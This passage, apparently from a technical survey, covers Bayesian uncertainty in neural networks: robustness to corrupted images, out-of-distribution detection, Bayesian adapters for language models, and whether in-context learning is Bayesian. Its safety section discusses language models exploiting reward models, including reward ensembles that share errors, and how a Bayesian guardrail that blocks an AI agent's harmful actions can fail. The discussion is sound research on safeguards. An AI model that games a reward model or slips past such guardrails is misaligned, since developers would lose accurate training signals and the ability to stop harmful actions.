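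Young accepts that an ensemble can produce true posterior samples if each member's starting weights come from the prior and training penalises moving away from them. In the hand-worked regression, each member would draw a starting slope from the prior, add fresh noise of variance 1 to every outcome, and minimise the squared error plus the squared distance from its starting slope. The members' slopes would then average 1.8, with a variance of exactly 0.1. For nonlinear networks, this method only approximates the posterior.

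## Neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian neural networks are reputed to become uncertain on inputs unlike their training data. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and networks with those settings should make similar predictions near the data and different ones elsewhere. If so, users could recognize an unfamiliar input by the large variance of the predictions.

This reputation combines two demands. The first is to stay accurate and calibrated under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output doesn't. For example, the network should still classify a blurred photograph of a ship as a ship, perhaps with less confidence. The second, called out-of-distribution detection, is to flag inputs that don't belong to the problem, such as a picture of a shirt given to a classifier of handwritten digits. The network should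 report a large variance for the shirt, but usually not for a slightly blurred ship.

Early comparisons were encouraging. In a well-known one, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, deep ensembles did much better than single networks on both demands, according to Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Dropout and mean-field inference had also done well under covariate shift. All these methods approximate the posterior, some crudely, so it was reasonable to expect a more accurate approximation to do even better.

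### Accuracy on corrupted images

The 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier from the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run described earlier was over five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network on clean photographs. But on the most heavily pixelated ones, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. People can still easily recognise what these pixelated photographs show.

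Izmailov and colleagues investigated with smaller networks, which they could sample many times. They trained some of them on handwritten digits from MNIST and tested them on corrupted digits. The table gives the percentage of digits that a network with two hidden layers classified correctly. The single network has the weights with the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights is a search for those weights.

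| Corruption | Single network | Mean-field inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Change of scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior most closely of the three methods, had the lowest accuracy on five of the six corruptions, though on two of those it was only slightly behind mean-field inference. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, had similar trouble. With one common prior, the Bayesian version did no better than random guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%. When the test images were photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks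 were almost 20 points behind.

Bayesian networks still did well on some unfamiliar inputs, such as digits that had been shifted, rotated or sheared. When Izmailov and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs from a different collection, the Bayesian ones beat the single network but not the ensemble.

The extra uncertainty did not fully make up for the lost accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian networks had better log scores and calibration than the single network on average, but they did much worse than the ensemble when the corruption was heavy. On the most heavily pixelated images, they were worse than the single network on both measures.

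### The dead-pixel lemma

Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the problem to parts of the image that never vary in training. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so many pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. The authors call these dead pixels. A unit $j$ in the first hidden layer computes

$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $b_j$ is a constant and $\phi$ is the rectified linear function, which turns negative values into zero. If pixel $k$ is dead, the argument runs as follows:

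1. The network multiplies $w_{kj}$ by zero in every training example, so the likelihood doesn't depend on $w_{kj}$.
2. The usual prior treats the weights as independent, so it is the product of $p(w_{kj})$ and a prior for all the other weights, $w_{\text{rest}}$.
3. The posterior is therefore

$$p(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w_{\text{rest}})\, p(w_{\text{rest}})\big]\; p(w_{kj})$$

4. The bracket doesn't involve $w_{kj}$, so the posterior of $w_{kj}$ is the same as its prior and is independent of the other weights.
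5. Every network sampled from the posterior has a random draw from the prior as its value of $w_{kj}$. If pixel $k$ has the value $c$ in a test image, the network adds $c\,w_{kj}$ to the input of unit $j$.

The same thing happened to the slope of the always-zero input in the earlier regression, but there the random slopes averaged out, so only the variance grew and the mean prediction stayed the same. The random weights in a network don't average out, because a rectified unit's output can rise with its input but can't fall below zero. Suppose the rest of the image gives a unit an input of 1, and $c\,w_{kj}$ has a standard deviation of 5 across the sampled networks. The unit should output 1, but its average output over the samples is 2.5. A unit with an input of −1 should output 0, but its average is 1.5. The corruption therefore changes the mean prediction as well as the variance.

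Noise lights up many dead pixels at once. Suppose there are 100 of them, each weight has a prior variance of 1/100, as in the MNIST experiments, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The dead pixels then add a random amount to each unit, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 9 \times 0.01} = 3$, and this amount differs between sampled networks. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, a bright enough dead pixel makes a sampled network's predicted class depend only on its random weights and not on the rest of the image.

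The same argument applies to any linear combination of pixels that is constant across the training data, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels that are always equal. Independent Gaussian priors with equal variances don't change under rotation, so we can rotate the inputs until the constant combination becomes a single dead input. In a convolutional network, no weight belongs to a single border pixel, but filter weights can have the same problem if some combination of pixels is constant in every small patch.

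To test this explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the digits only along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation in the training images affected the Bayesian and single networks about equally. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation hardly affected the single network but badly damaged the Bayesian network's performance. This is strong evidence because the experiment changes the proposed cause directly. The explanation also accounts for why convolutional Bayesian networks coped well with shifted digits, since shifting a digit leaves its small patches mostly unchanged.

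A Bayesian network can also do worse than a single network without any corruption if the training set is very small, probably because more directions happen to stay constant in the training data. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network classified 53.4% of test digits correctly and the single network 66.4%. With 1,000, they were about equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

### Why cruder methods escape

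A single network avoids this problem because it is trained to maximize the posterior. The posterior contains $p(w_{kj})$ as a separate factor, so it peaks where $w_{kj}$ has its most probable value under the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. If the weights on a dead pixel are zero, whatever later appears there doesn't affect the network's output. Even without a penalty on large weights, these weights usually start close to zero, and the training data don't move them. When Izmailov and colleagues started them at larger values, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

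A deep ensemble averages several networks that each ignore dead pixels, so it ignores them too. Dropout removes units from a network whose weights on dead pixels are already near zero. Mean-field inference matches the prior for a truly dead pixel, but it can't represent most other combinations of weights that the data don't constrain, and it underestimates their variance. All three methods are therefore robust partly because they leave out uncertainty that the exact posterior contains.

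Ignoring the border works well for digits because nothing important appears there, but the training data contain no evidence for this, since the border was always black. Suppose a network is trained to monitor a machine from photographs of its control panel, and one warning light is never on in those photographs. If the light later comes on, a single network or an ensemble with near-zero weights on those pixels will ignore it, and its variance will hardly change. The exact posterior would give a larger variance, though its prediction might also be poor.

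### Better priors and longer sampling

Running the sampler longer does little to solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened digits was about 23% after both 10 and 1,200 samples. On digits with a stripe it rose from 28% to 38%, but most of that gain came within the first 100 samples. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but worsened results on brightened and striped digits.

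In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) used far larger sampling budgets than earlier studies. They found that having more weights than necessary gives the posterior of the weights a definite structure and aligns it with the prior. More accurate sampling may therefore reproduce the prior's influence more faithfully without reducing it. However, this result concerns weights, and uncertain weights don't always mean uncertain predictions, as Rügamer's example of two units sharing the work of one showed.

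Changing the prior has more effect, but only if the change addresses the uninformed directions. Izmailov and colleagues tried several priors with heavier or lighter tails than the Gaussian, and all of them did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. They then designed a prior for the first-layer weights based on the inputs themselves:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

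Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior variance is large in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, and only $\epsilon$ in directions where they don't vary at all. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the small patches.

With a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was the only Bayesian variant whose log scores and calibration consistently matched those of the ensemble. But the Bayesian network with this prior was less accurate than a single network on images with altered contrast, and the prior did not really help with brightened or foggy digits.

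Changes in brightness needed a second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times that sum. If the change is large and negative, the rectified units output zero everywhere and the network loses the features it has learned. The second prior greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits, but not on digits with Gaussian noise.

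Each prior protects only against a kind of change that the modeller has anticipated. In another experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct label in training but not in testing. A convolutional Bayesian network with an ordinary prior classified 64.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 48.6% for the single network and 73.0% for the ensemble. The covariance-based prior made almost no difference, at 64.4%. This prior gives the largest variance to the directions that vary most in the training data, and these included the misleading pixels.

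The covariance-based prior also makes some unfamiliar inputs harder to flag. In the earlier regression, it would give the slope of the always-zero input $z$ a variance of only $\epsilon$, so the predictive variance would hardly rise when $z$ changed. This is an improvement if $z$ has no effect on the outcome, but otherwise the prediction could be wrong with little added variance to indicate it. The original prior is therefore better for flagging nonzero values of $z$, even though it can harm a network's accuracy.

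### Whether the variance follows the data

Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires the parameter variance to be small near the training data and large elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule does not ensure this. Suppose a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. A few observations can identify the right one, and the parameter variance then vanishes everywhere, including far from the data.

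A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel does behave as the reputation suggests. Its variance at a new input $x_*$, from the earlier formula, is

$$k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on those inputs and on $x_*$. The first term is the same at every input. The second resembles a standard estimate of the density of the data, which places a small bump on each training input and adds the bumps up. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the data.

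To test whether neural networks behave the same way, D'Angelo and Henning used a result Neal proved in 1996. In a network with one very wide hidden layer, the output is the sum of many small independent contributions. If the prior variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the width, the central limit theorem makes the prior over functions a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function $\phi$. Bayesian inference with this process is exact for regression with Gaussian noise, so errors in sampling can't explain the results.

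For rectified linear units without constants $b_j$, and with the prior variances suitably scaled, the kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \frac{|x|\,|x'|}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. It differs from the squared exponential kernel in two ways. The prior variance is $|x|^2$, so it is larger for larger inputs before any data come in. The correlation between two function values depends on the angle between the inputs and not on the distance. The table compares the two kernels after one noise-free observation at the point (1, 0).

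| New input | Distance from the observation | Variance, squared exponential | Variance, rectified linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.009 |
| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |

Without constants (biases), the rectified linear network has no uncertainty at (10, 0), nine units from the only observation, at (1, 0). Multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the observation also determines the output at (10, 0). Including the constants weakens this effect because they act like an extra input that always equals 1, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) no longer lie in exactly the same direction.

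D'Angelo and Henning included the constants and trained on 20 points in two clusters. Infinitely wide networks with several common activation functions all fitted the data well, but their uncertainty elsewhere varied greatly between activation functions and didn't follow the distribution of the inputs. Networks with cosine units had a kernel close to the squared exponential, and their uncertainty did rise away from the clusters.

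They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample networks of ordinary width, and found similar patterns even at moderate widths. In a harder test, the training points formed two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or in the gap between the rings. Rectified linear networks weren't especially uncertain in either place, but networks with bell-shaped units were, although their uncertainty decreased far from the origin.

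The prior on the weights matters as much as the activation function. In one regression, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two Gaussian priors, one of which narrowed as the layer got wider. Both versions fitted the data, but their uncertainty away from it was very different. Researchers can design a prior on the weights to imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but existing methods do this only within a region that the modeller picks beforehand, so they are little help with inputs that nobody expected.

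A prior that improves predictions can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 points from a sine wave, one with a squared exponential kernel and the other with a kernel that allows only repeating functions. The second had about half the test error, 0.014 compared with 0.029, but its predictive variance stayed small far outside the range of the data. If the function really does repeat, the prior and the data together determine the answer there, so the small variance is justified even though the inputs are unlike any in the training set.

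### Detection on real images

The advantage of the squared exponential kernel largely disappears with images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 images at a time. They checked whether the variance was higher for other digits, or for pictures of clothing, than for new images of the two training digits. Their score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

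| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length-scale 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length-scale 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length-scale 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Rectified linear, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The rectified linear kernel did about as well on other digits and slightly better on clothing. Straight-line distance across 784 pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images look, and some unfamiliar images were closer to the training set than some new images of the familiar kind. No length-scale could therefore give all the familiar images a lower variance than all the unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning's argument shows that detection has no general guarantee, although their results show that it can work well on particular images.

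A much larger comparison gives little support to the idea that Bayesian networks are especially good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduce a software library for uncertainty methods and use it to test 23 of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Near" images resemble the training classes but belong to none of them, while "far" images are more obviously different. The scores are on the same scale as before.

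| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian network, variational inference | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

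The variational Bayesian network never beat the single network, which has no parameter variance. The Laplace approximation beat the single network on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble beat the single network throughout, and the credal wrapper did better than the ensemble. A credal method represents a prediction as a set of probability distributions, and this one uses the range of probabilities that an ensemble's members give each class. On ImageNet, it would still rate a far image as less uncertain than a familiar one about 17% of the time.

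These results fit the older evidence. D'Angelo and Henning cite the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues among studies in which Bayesian networks were often only marginally better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than networks without parameter uncertainty. But the Bayesian network in the new benchmark used variational inference, so its low scores may be due to the approximation. The benchmark doesn't show how well a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would do on the same images.

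The choice of disagreement measure can matter more than the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues normally used mutual information, with which the deep ensemble scored 0.901 at separating CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. When they switched to a measure based on how far the members differ over the most likely class, the ensemble's score fell to 0.799 and dropout's fell from 0.838 to 0.608. The second measure is zero whenever all the members predict the same class, as they usually do even on unfamiliar images.

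## Language models and safety proposals that rely on Bayesian uncertainty

Large language models have billions of weights, far too many for the kind of sampling that Izmailov and colleagues ran on a small image classifier. Researchers who want a posterior for a language model therefore treat a small part of it as uncertain and keep the rest fixed. The resulting variance measures uncertainty about that part alone. This limitation matters for several proposals to make AI systems safer by having them act cautiously when uncertain.

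### Bayesian adapters

The uncertain part is usually a low-rank adapter, a small addition that adjusts a pretrained model to a new task. Let $W_0$ be one of the model's weight matrices, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Fine-tuning leaves $W_0$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the layer then uses $W_0 + BA$. If $n$ and $d$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over $\Delta = (A, B)$ and predicts with

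$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta)\, p(\Delta \mid D)\, d\Delta$$

This formula treats $W_0$ as known exactly. That is like fixing the slope $v$ at a value from earlier training and learning only $w$ in the regression with the always-zero input $z$. The predictive variance at $x = 1$, $z = 3$ would then be 1.1 instead of 10.1. If the fixed slope were off by 1, the prediction would be off by 3, but the variance would still be 1.1. Similarly, all the sampled adapters share any mistake from pretraining that the fine-tuning data don't correct.

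Many methods also leave out part of the adapter's uncertainty. BLoB fits a mean-field Gaussian to $A$ but uses a single estimate of $B$. ScalaBL treats only $r$ numbers per layer as uncertain, so it has 8 variances where BLoB has 32,768. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off some of the $r$ components that add up to $BA$. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds as much random noise to a trained adapter as it can without raising the log loss on the training set by more than about 0.3%. More data of the same kind would narrow an exact posterior but leave this noise about the same, a fault TFB shares with dropout.

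Fine-tuned models do need some correction. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning made a model much more confident but only slightly more accurate on a set of maths problems with diagrams. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 51.3%, while log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76. They also compared the main remedies on several tasks. The results below are for school science questions and the smallest model they tested, which has 0.6 billion weights. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into 15 groups by confidence.

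| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.1% | 0.363 | 3.96 |
| Dropout | 60.8% | 0.348 | 3.88 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 62.3% | 0.245 | 2.53 |
| TFB | 60.4% | 0.224 | 2.03 |
| Temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.084 | 1.06 |
| Laplace | 58.3% | 0.057 | 1.03 |
| ScalaBL | 62.8% | 0.122 | 1.02 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.90 |

Temperature scaling isn't Bayesian. It adjusts the confidence of all predictions with one number, chosen on held-out data, and has no parameter variance. Yet here it cut the calibration error by 77% and the log loss by 73%. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method cut calibration error by up to 84% and log loss by up to 76% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.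 But because a non-Bayesian method can also produce large improvements, such an improvement over an ordinary adapter is weak evidence that a method's posterior is accurate.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who only wants calibrated answers to familiar questions should probably use temperature scaling. On a commonsense task with training sets of 160 to 10,234 examples, the Bayesian methods had better log loss and calibration than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but all methods gave similar results when it was large. When heavy noise covered radiology images, most Bayesian adapters were much less confident in their wrong answers than ordinary adapters were, although temperature scaling again did about as well.

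The Bayesian methods had their clearest advantage in active learning. Starting from ten labelled examples, each method repeatedly chose ten more to label, and all the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a better log loss than the single-adapter methods. However, these Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information while the single-adapter methods used total entropy, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better choices from that of averaging. ScalaBL, whose development Samplawski had led, did especially well. All the sampling methods needed ten passes through the network for each prediction, and Laplace needed far more memory than the others.

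### The Llama 3 comparison

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, sampled a much larger part of a language model. They treated the 218 million weights in the last attention layer of Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights in all, as uncertain. They trained this layer on science textbooks with ten Markov chains in parallel and kept one sample from each. They then asked the model to supply the last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan, which served as the unfamiliar text.

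As in the image tests, the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here it measures how well higher uncertainty distinguishes Samoan statements from English ones.

| Model | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Log loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Total entropy | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Single fine-tuned model | Total entropy | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten parallel chains | Total entropy | 0.90 | 4.40 |
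| Ten parallel chains | Mutual information | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| One long chain | Total entropy | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| One long chain | Mutual information | 0.17 | 4.28 |

Using ten chains instead of a single model raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95, and two thirds of that gain came before splitting the uncertainty into two kinds. Log loss on English was slightly worse with ten chains, and the typical probability given to the right word fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. However, the single model's loss also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

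The last row shows that relying on disagreement can be misleading. With samples from one long chain, mutual information was higher for the Samoan statement than for the English one only 17% of the time. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed around one peak of the posterior, so its samples were too similar. But similarity alone would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The samples must have disagreed systematically less about Samoan than about English, so a user who trusted the measure would have had more confidence in the model's predictions for the less familiar language.

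The experiment didn't include an ordinary ensemble of ten fine-tuned models, so we can't tell whether sampling from the posterior helped or whether any ten models would have done as well. Samoan is also easy to tell from English, so a false but fluent English sentence would be a harder and more useful test. Sommer and Rügamer, who cite the result in favour of sampling, acknowledge that current applications typically involve only millions of parameters.

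### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains examples of a task, the model can often perform that task on a new input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have argued that it is implicit Bayesian inference, in which pretraining supplies a prior over tasks and the prompt supplies the data. If so, the model would already have a posterior over tasks without needing adapters.

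Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, averaged over the possible observations in between. In the coin example from the first section, the probability of a head after three heads is 0.74. If the fourth toss is a head, the probability for the fifth rises to 0.76, and if it is a tail, it falls to 0.69. Weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail on the fourth toss, these average 0.74 again. Simulating the fourth toss gives a model no new information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average.

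The property can also be used to recover parameter uncertainty from a model that outputs only total predictions. Suppose a Bayesian model simulates thousands of further tosses after the three heads, and repeats this many times. In about 80% of the simulated futures, the share of heads will settle near 0.8, and in the rest it will settle near 0.5. The distribution of these shares is the posterior over the coin's bias. But if the model's predictions drift as it conditions on its own output, the distribution can't be interpreted as a posterior.

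Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they simulated 25 more, but failures were more common when they simulated 100. Every model tested on Gaussian numbers except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and disease written in ordinary language. The spread across simulations should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer, but it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few examples.

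Language models use the position of each word, so reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answer. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this a clear violation of exchangeability, the condition that order doesn't matter. Its method averages over reorderings of the prompt, which takes more computation for each prediction.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that such models can't be exactly Bayesian, but measure how much this adds to their log loss. After seeing 256 random zeros and ones, two Qwen2.5 models lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits more per prediction than the Bayesian answer would have. A predictor that gives a fair coin a 58% chance of heads has an extra loss of 0.020 bits. That error is small for someone betting on the next toss, but after 256 tosses the posterior standard deviation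 of the coin's probability is only about 3 percentage points, so the error can be larger than the uncertainty a user would want to read from the model.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer ordinary multiple-choice questions repeatedly, with its earlier answers to the same question in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. They drifted less when the prompt already contained five "seed" answers that the model had generated separately. The researchers also fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones, and measured the effect on its accuracy and calibration on a set of commonsense questions.

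| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 78% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned for consistency, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Seeding made the model more consistent and greatly improved its log loss compared with asking the question directly, but nearly doubled its calibration error. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration. For example, a model that picked one of its earlier answers at random each time, regardless of the question, would satisfy the property exactly.

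Uncertainty about the task in the prompt is also different from uncertainty about the weights. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained small language-model-style networks on sums of the form $ax + by$, reduced to a remainder. The networks had to infer the hidden $a$ and $b$ from examples in the prompt. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 32, the uncertainty classified as aleatoric fell. A few examples can leave $a$ and $b$ undetermined, so every plausible setting of the weights should give a spread-out prediction. The standard split counts that spread as noise, although more examples would remove it. A user who looked only at the disagreement between sampled weights would miss this uncertainty, and in these experiments that disagreement rose at first as examples were added.

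### Reward models that share an error

Developers often train a language model with a second network, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If training goes on long enough, the language model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

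An obvious precaution is to train several reward models and penalise answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways of doing this. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other uses

$$\bar R - \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give an answer scores of 9, 2 and 1. The average is 4 and the variance is 12.7, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the answer gets 2.7. In experiments where a larger reward model stood in for human judges, both methods reduced the problem compared with using a single reward model.

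But suppose all three models learned from their training data that longer answers are better. A long, empty answer might then score 9 from each of them. The variance would be zero, so there would be no penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation without eliminating it, because the members often make similar errors. Readings from one instrument can share a calibration error in the same way, but a language model trained against the ensemble is also rewarded for finding answers that all the members overrate.

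Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members had been pretrained separately, from different random starts, than when they shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. This supports the concern about Bayesian adapters, whose samples all share one base model. Separate pretraining takes much more compute, and the members can still share errors that come from the data.

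### Blocking actions that a plausible hypothesis rates as harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes using the posterior to check an AI system's actions before it takes them. Each hypothesis about the world gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities can hide a danger. If one hypothesis with posterior probability 0.01 predicts certain harm and the others predict none, the average is only 1%. The paper suggests giving more weight to the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

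One version of the argument works even if the data depend on earlier events. Write $h^*$ for the true hypothesis and $\pi(h^*)$ for its prior probability. Its posterior probability is

$$p(h^* \mid D) = \pi(h^*)\,\frac{p(D \mid h^*)}{p(D)}$$

where $p(D)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. If the data really come from $h^*$, the ratio $p(D)/p(D \mid h^*)$ has an average of 1, and the chance that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The limit on hypercompression in a correct model rests on the same fact. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below $\delta\,\pi(h^*)$.

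The guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis whose posterior probability is above that threshold. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, these hypotheses always include the true one, so this highest value is at least the true probability of harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the value exceeds a set limit.

Nobody knows $\pi(h^*)$, so someone has to choose the threshold. If they assume that $\pi(h^*)$ is at least 0.01 and set $\delta$ to 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. Up to 2,000 hypotheses could be above it, and any one of them could block an action. A realistic description of the world would probably have a far smaller prior probability, which would require a lower threshold. That threshold would admit so many strange hypotheses that the guardrail might block almost everything.

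The computation is also very demanding. The system needs a posterior over hypotheses about the world, and for each action it must search for the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. Ordinary sampling is a poor way to search because it rarely draws improbable hypotheses. Ten samples, as in the Llama 3 experiment, have a 0.5% chance of including a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.0005, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 6,000 samples. Bengio hopes to train neural networks to sample hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability, but then the guarantee also depends on how well those networks have learned.

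The assumption that the truth has nonzero prior probability is more troubling, because when it is false, more data can make the guardrail less safe. Suppose an action is harmful if a coin's chance of heads is below 0.75. The true chance is 0.7, but the system considers only 0.5 and 0.8, with equal prior probabilities. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the guardrail drops hypotheses whose posterior probability is below 0.025. At first both hypotheses are plausible, and the guardrail rightly blocks the action because 0.5 implies harm. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the posterior probability of 0.5 is 0.0044, so the guardrail drops it and approves the action. The remaining hypothesis, 0.8, fits the data better but wrongly implies that the action is safe.

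### Spurious correlations in the posterior

Critics of Bayesian safety proposals object that a posterior over neural networks will make the same mistakes as the networks people already train. If a feature predicts the right answer throughout the training data but not in deployment, most networks that fit the data may rely on it, and a posterior based on the usual prior will then consist mostly of such networks. Its predictions should resemble those of a large ensemble. Critics also ask why, if some other prior would avoid the mistake, developers couldn't use that prior to regularise an ordinary network instead.

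The experiment with ten misleading pixels partly supports them. Averaging over the posterior reduced reliance on the pixels but didn't remove it, and an ensemble did better.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach answer that an ensemble might have to be extremely large to match the posterior, and that guarantees may be easier to prove for a Bayesian learner. They also hope for interpretable priors and a way to work out what would follow from a very improbable event, such as the system carrying out a particular complex plan. Critics reply that an ensemble of interpretable models would provide most of these benefits, so the hard part is making the models interpretable.

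That reply is convincing for average predictions but less so for the harm guardrail, which can work even if most of the posterior is wrong. If one network in a thousand ignores the misleading feature and predicts harm, an average over the posterior will barely change, and an ensemble of ten will probably not include that network. A guardrail with a low enough threshold would block the action if its search found that network. Nobody has shown how to do this search in a large model, or how to keep it from also finding a network that predicts harm from every harmless action.

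## How to test a predictive variance

A predictive variance can be wrong because the program computed the posterior badly or because the model doesn't match the world. Simulated data can expose bad computation because the true parameters are known. Detecting a wrong model requires real data.

### Errors in the computation

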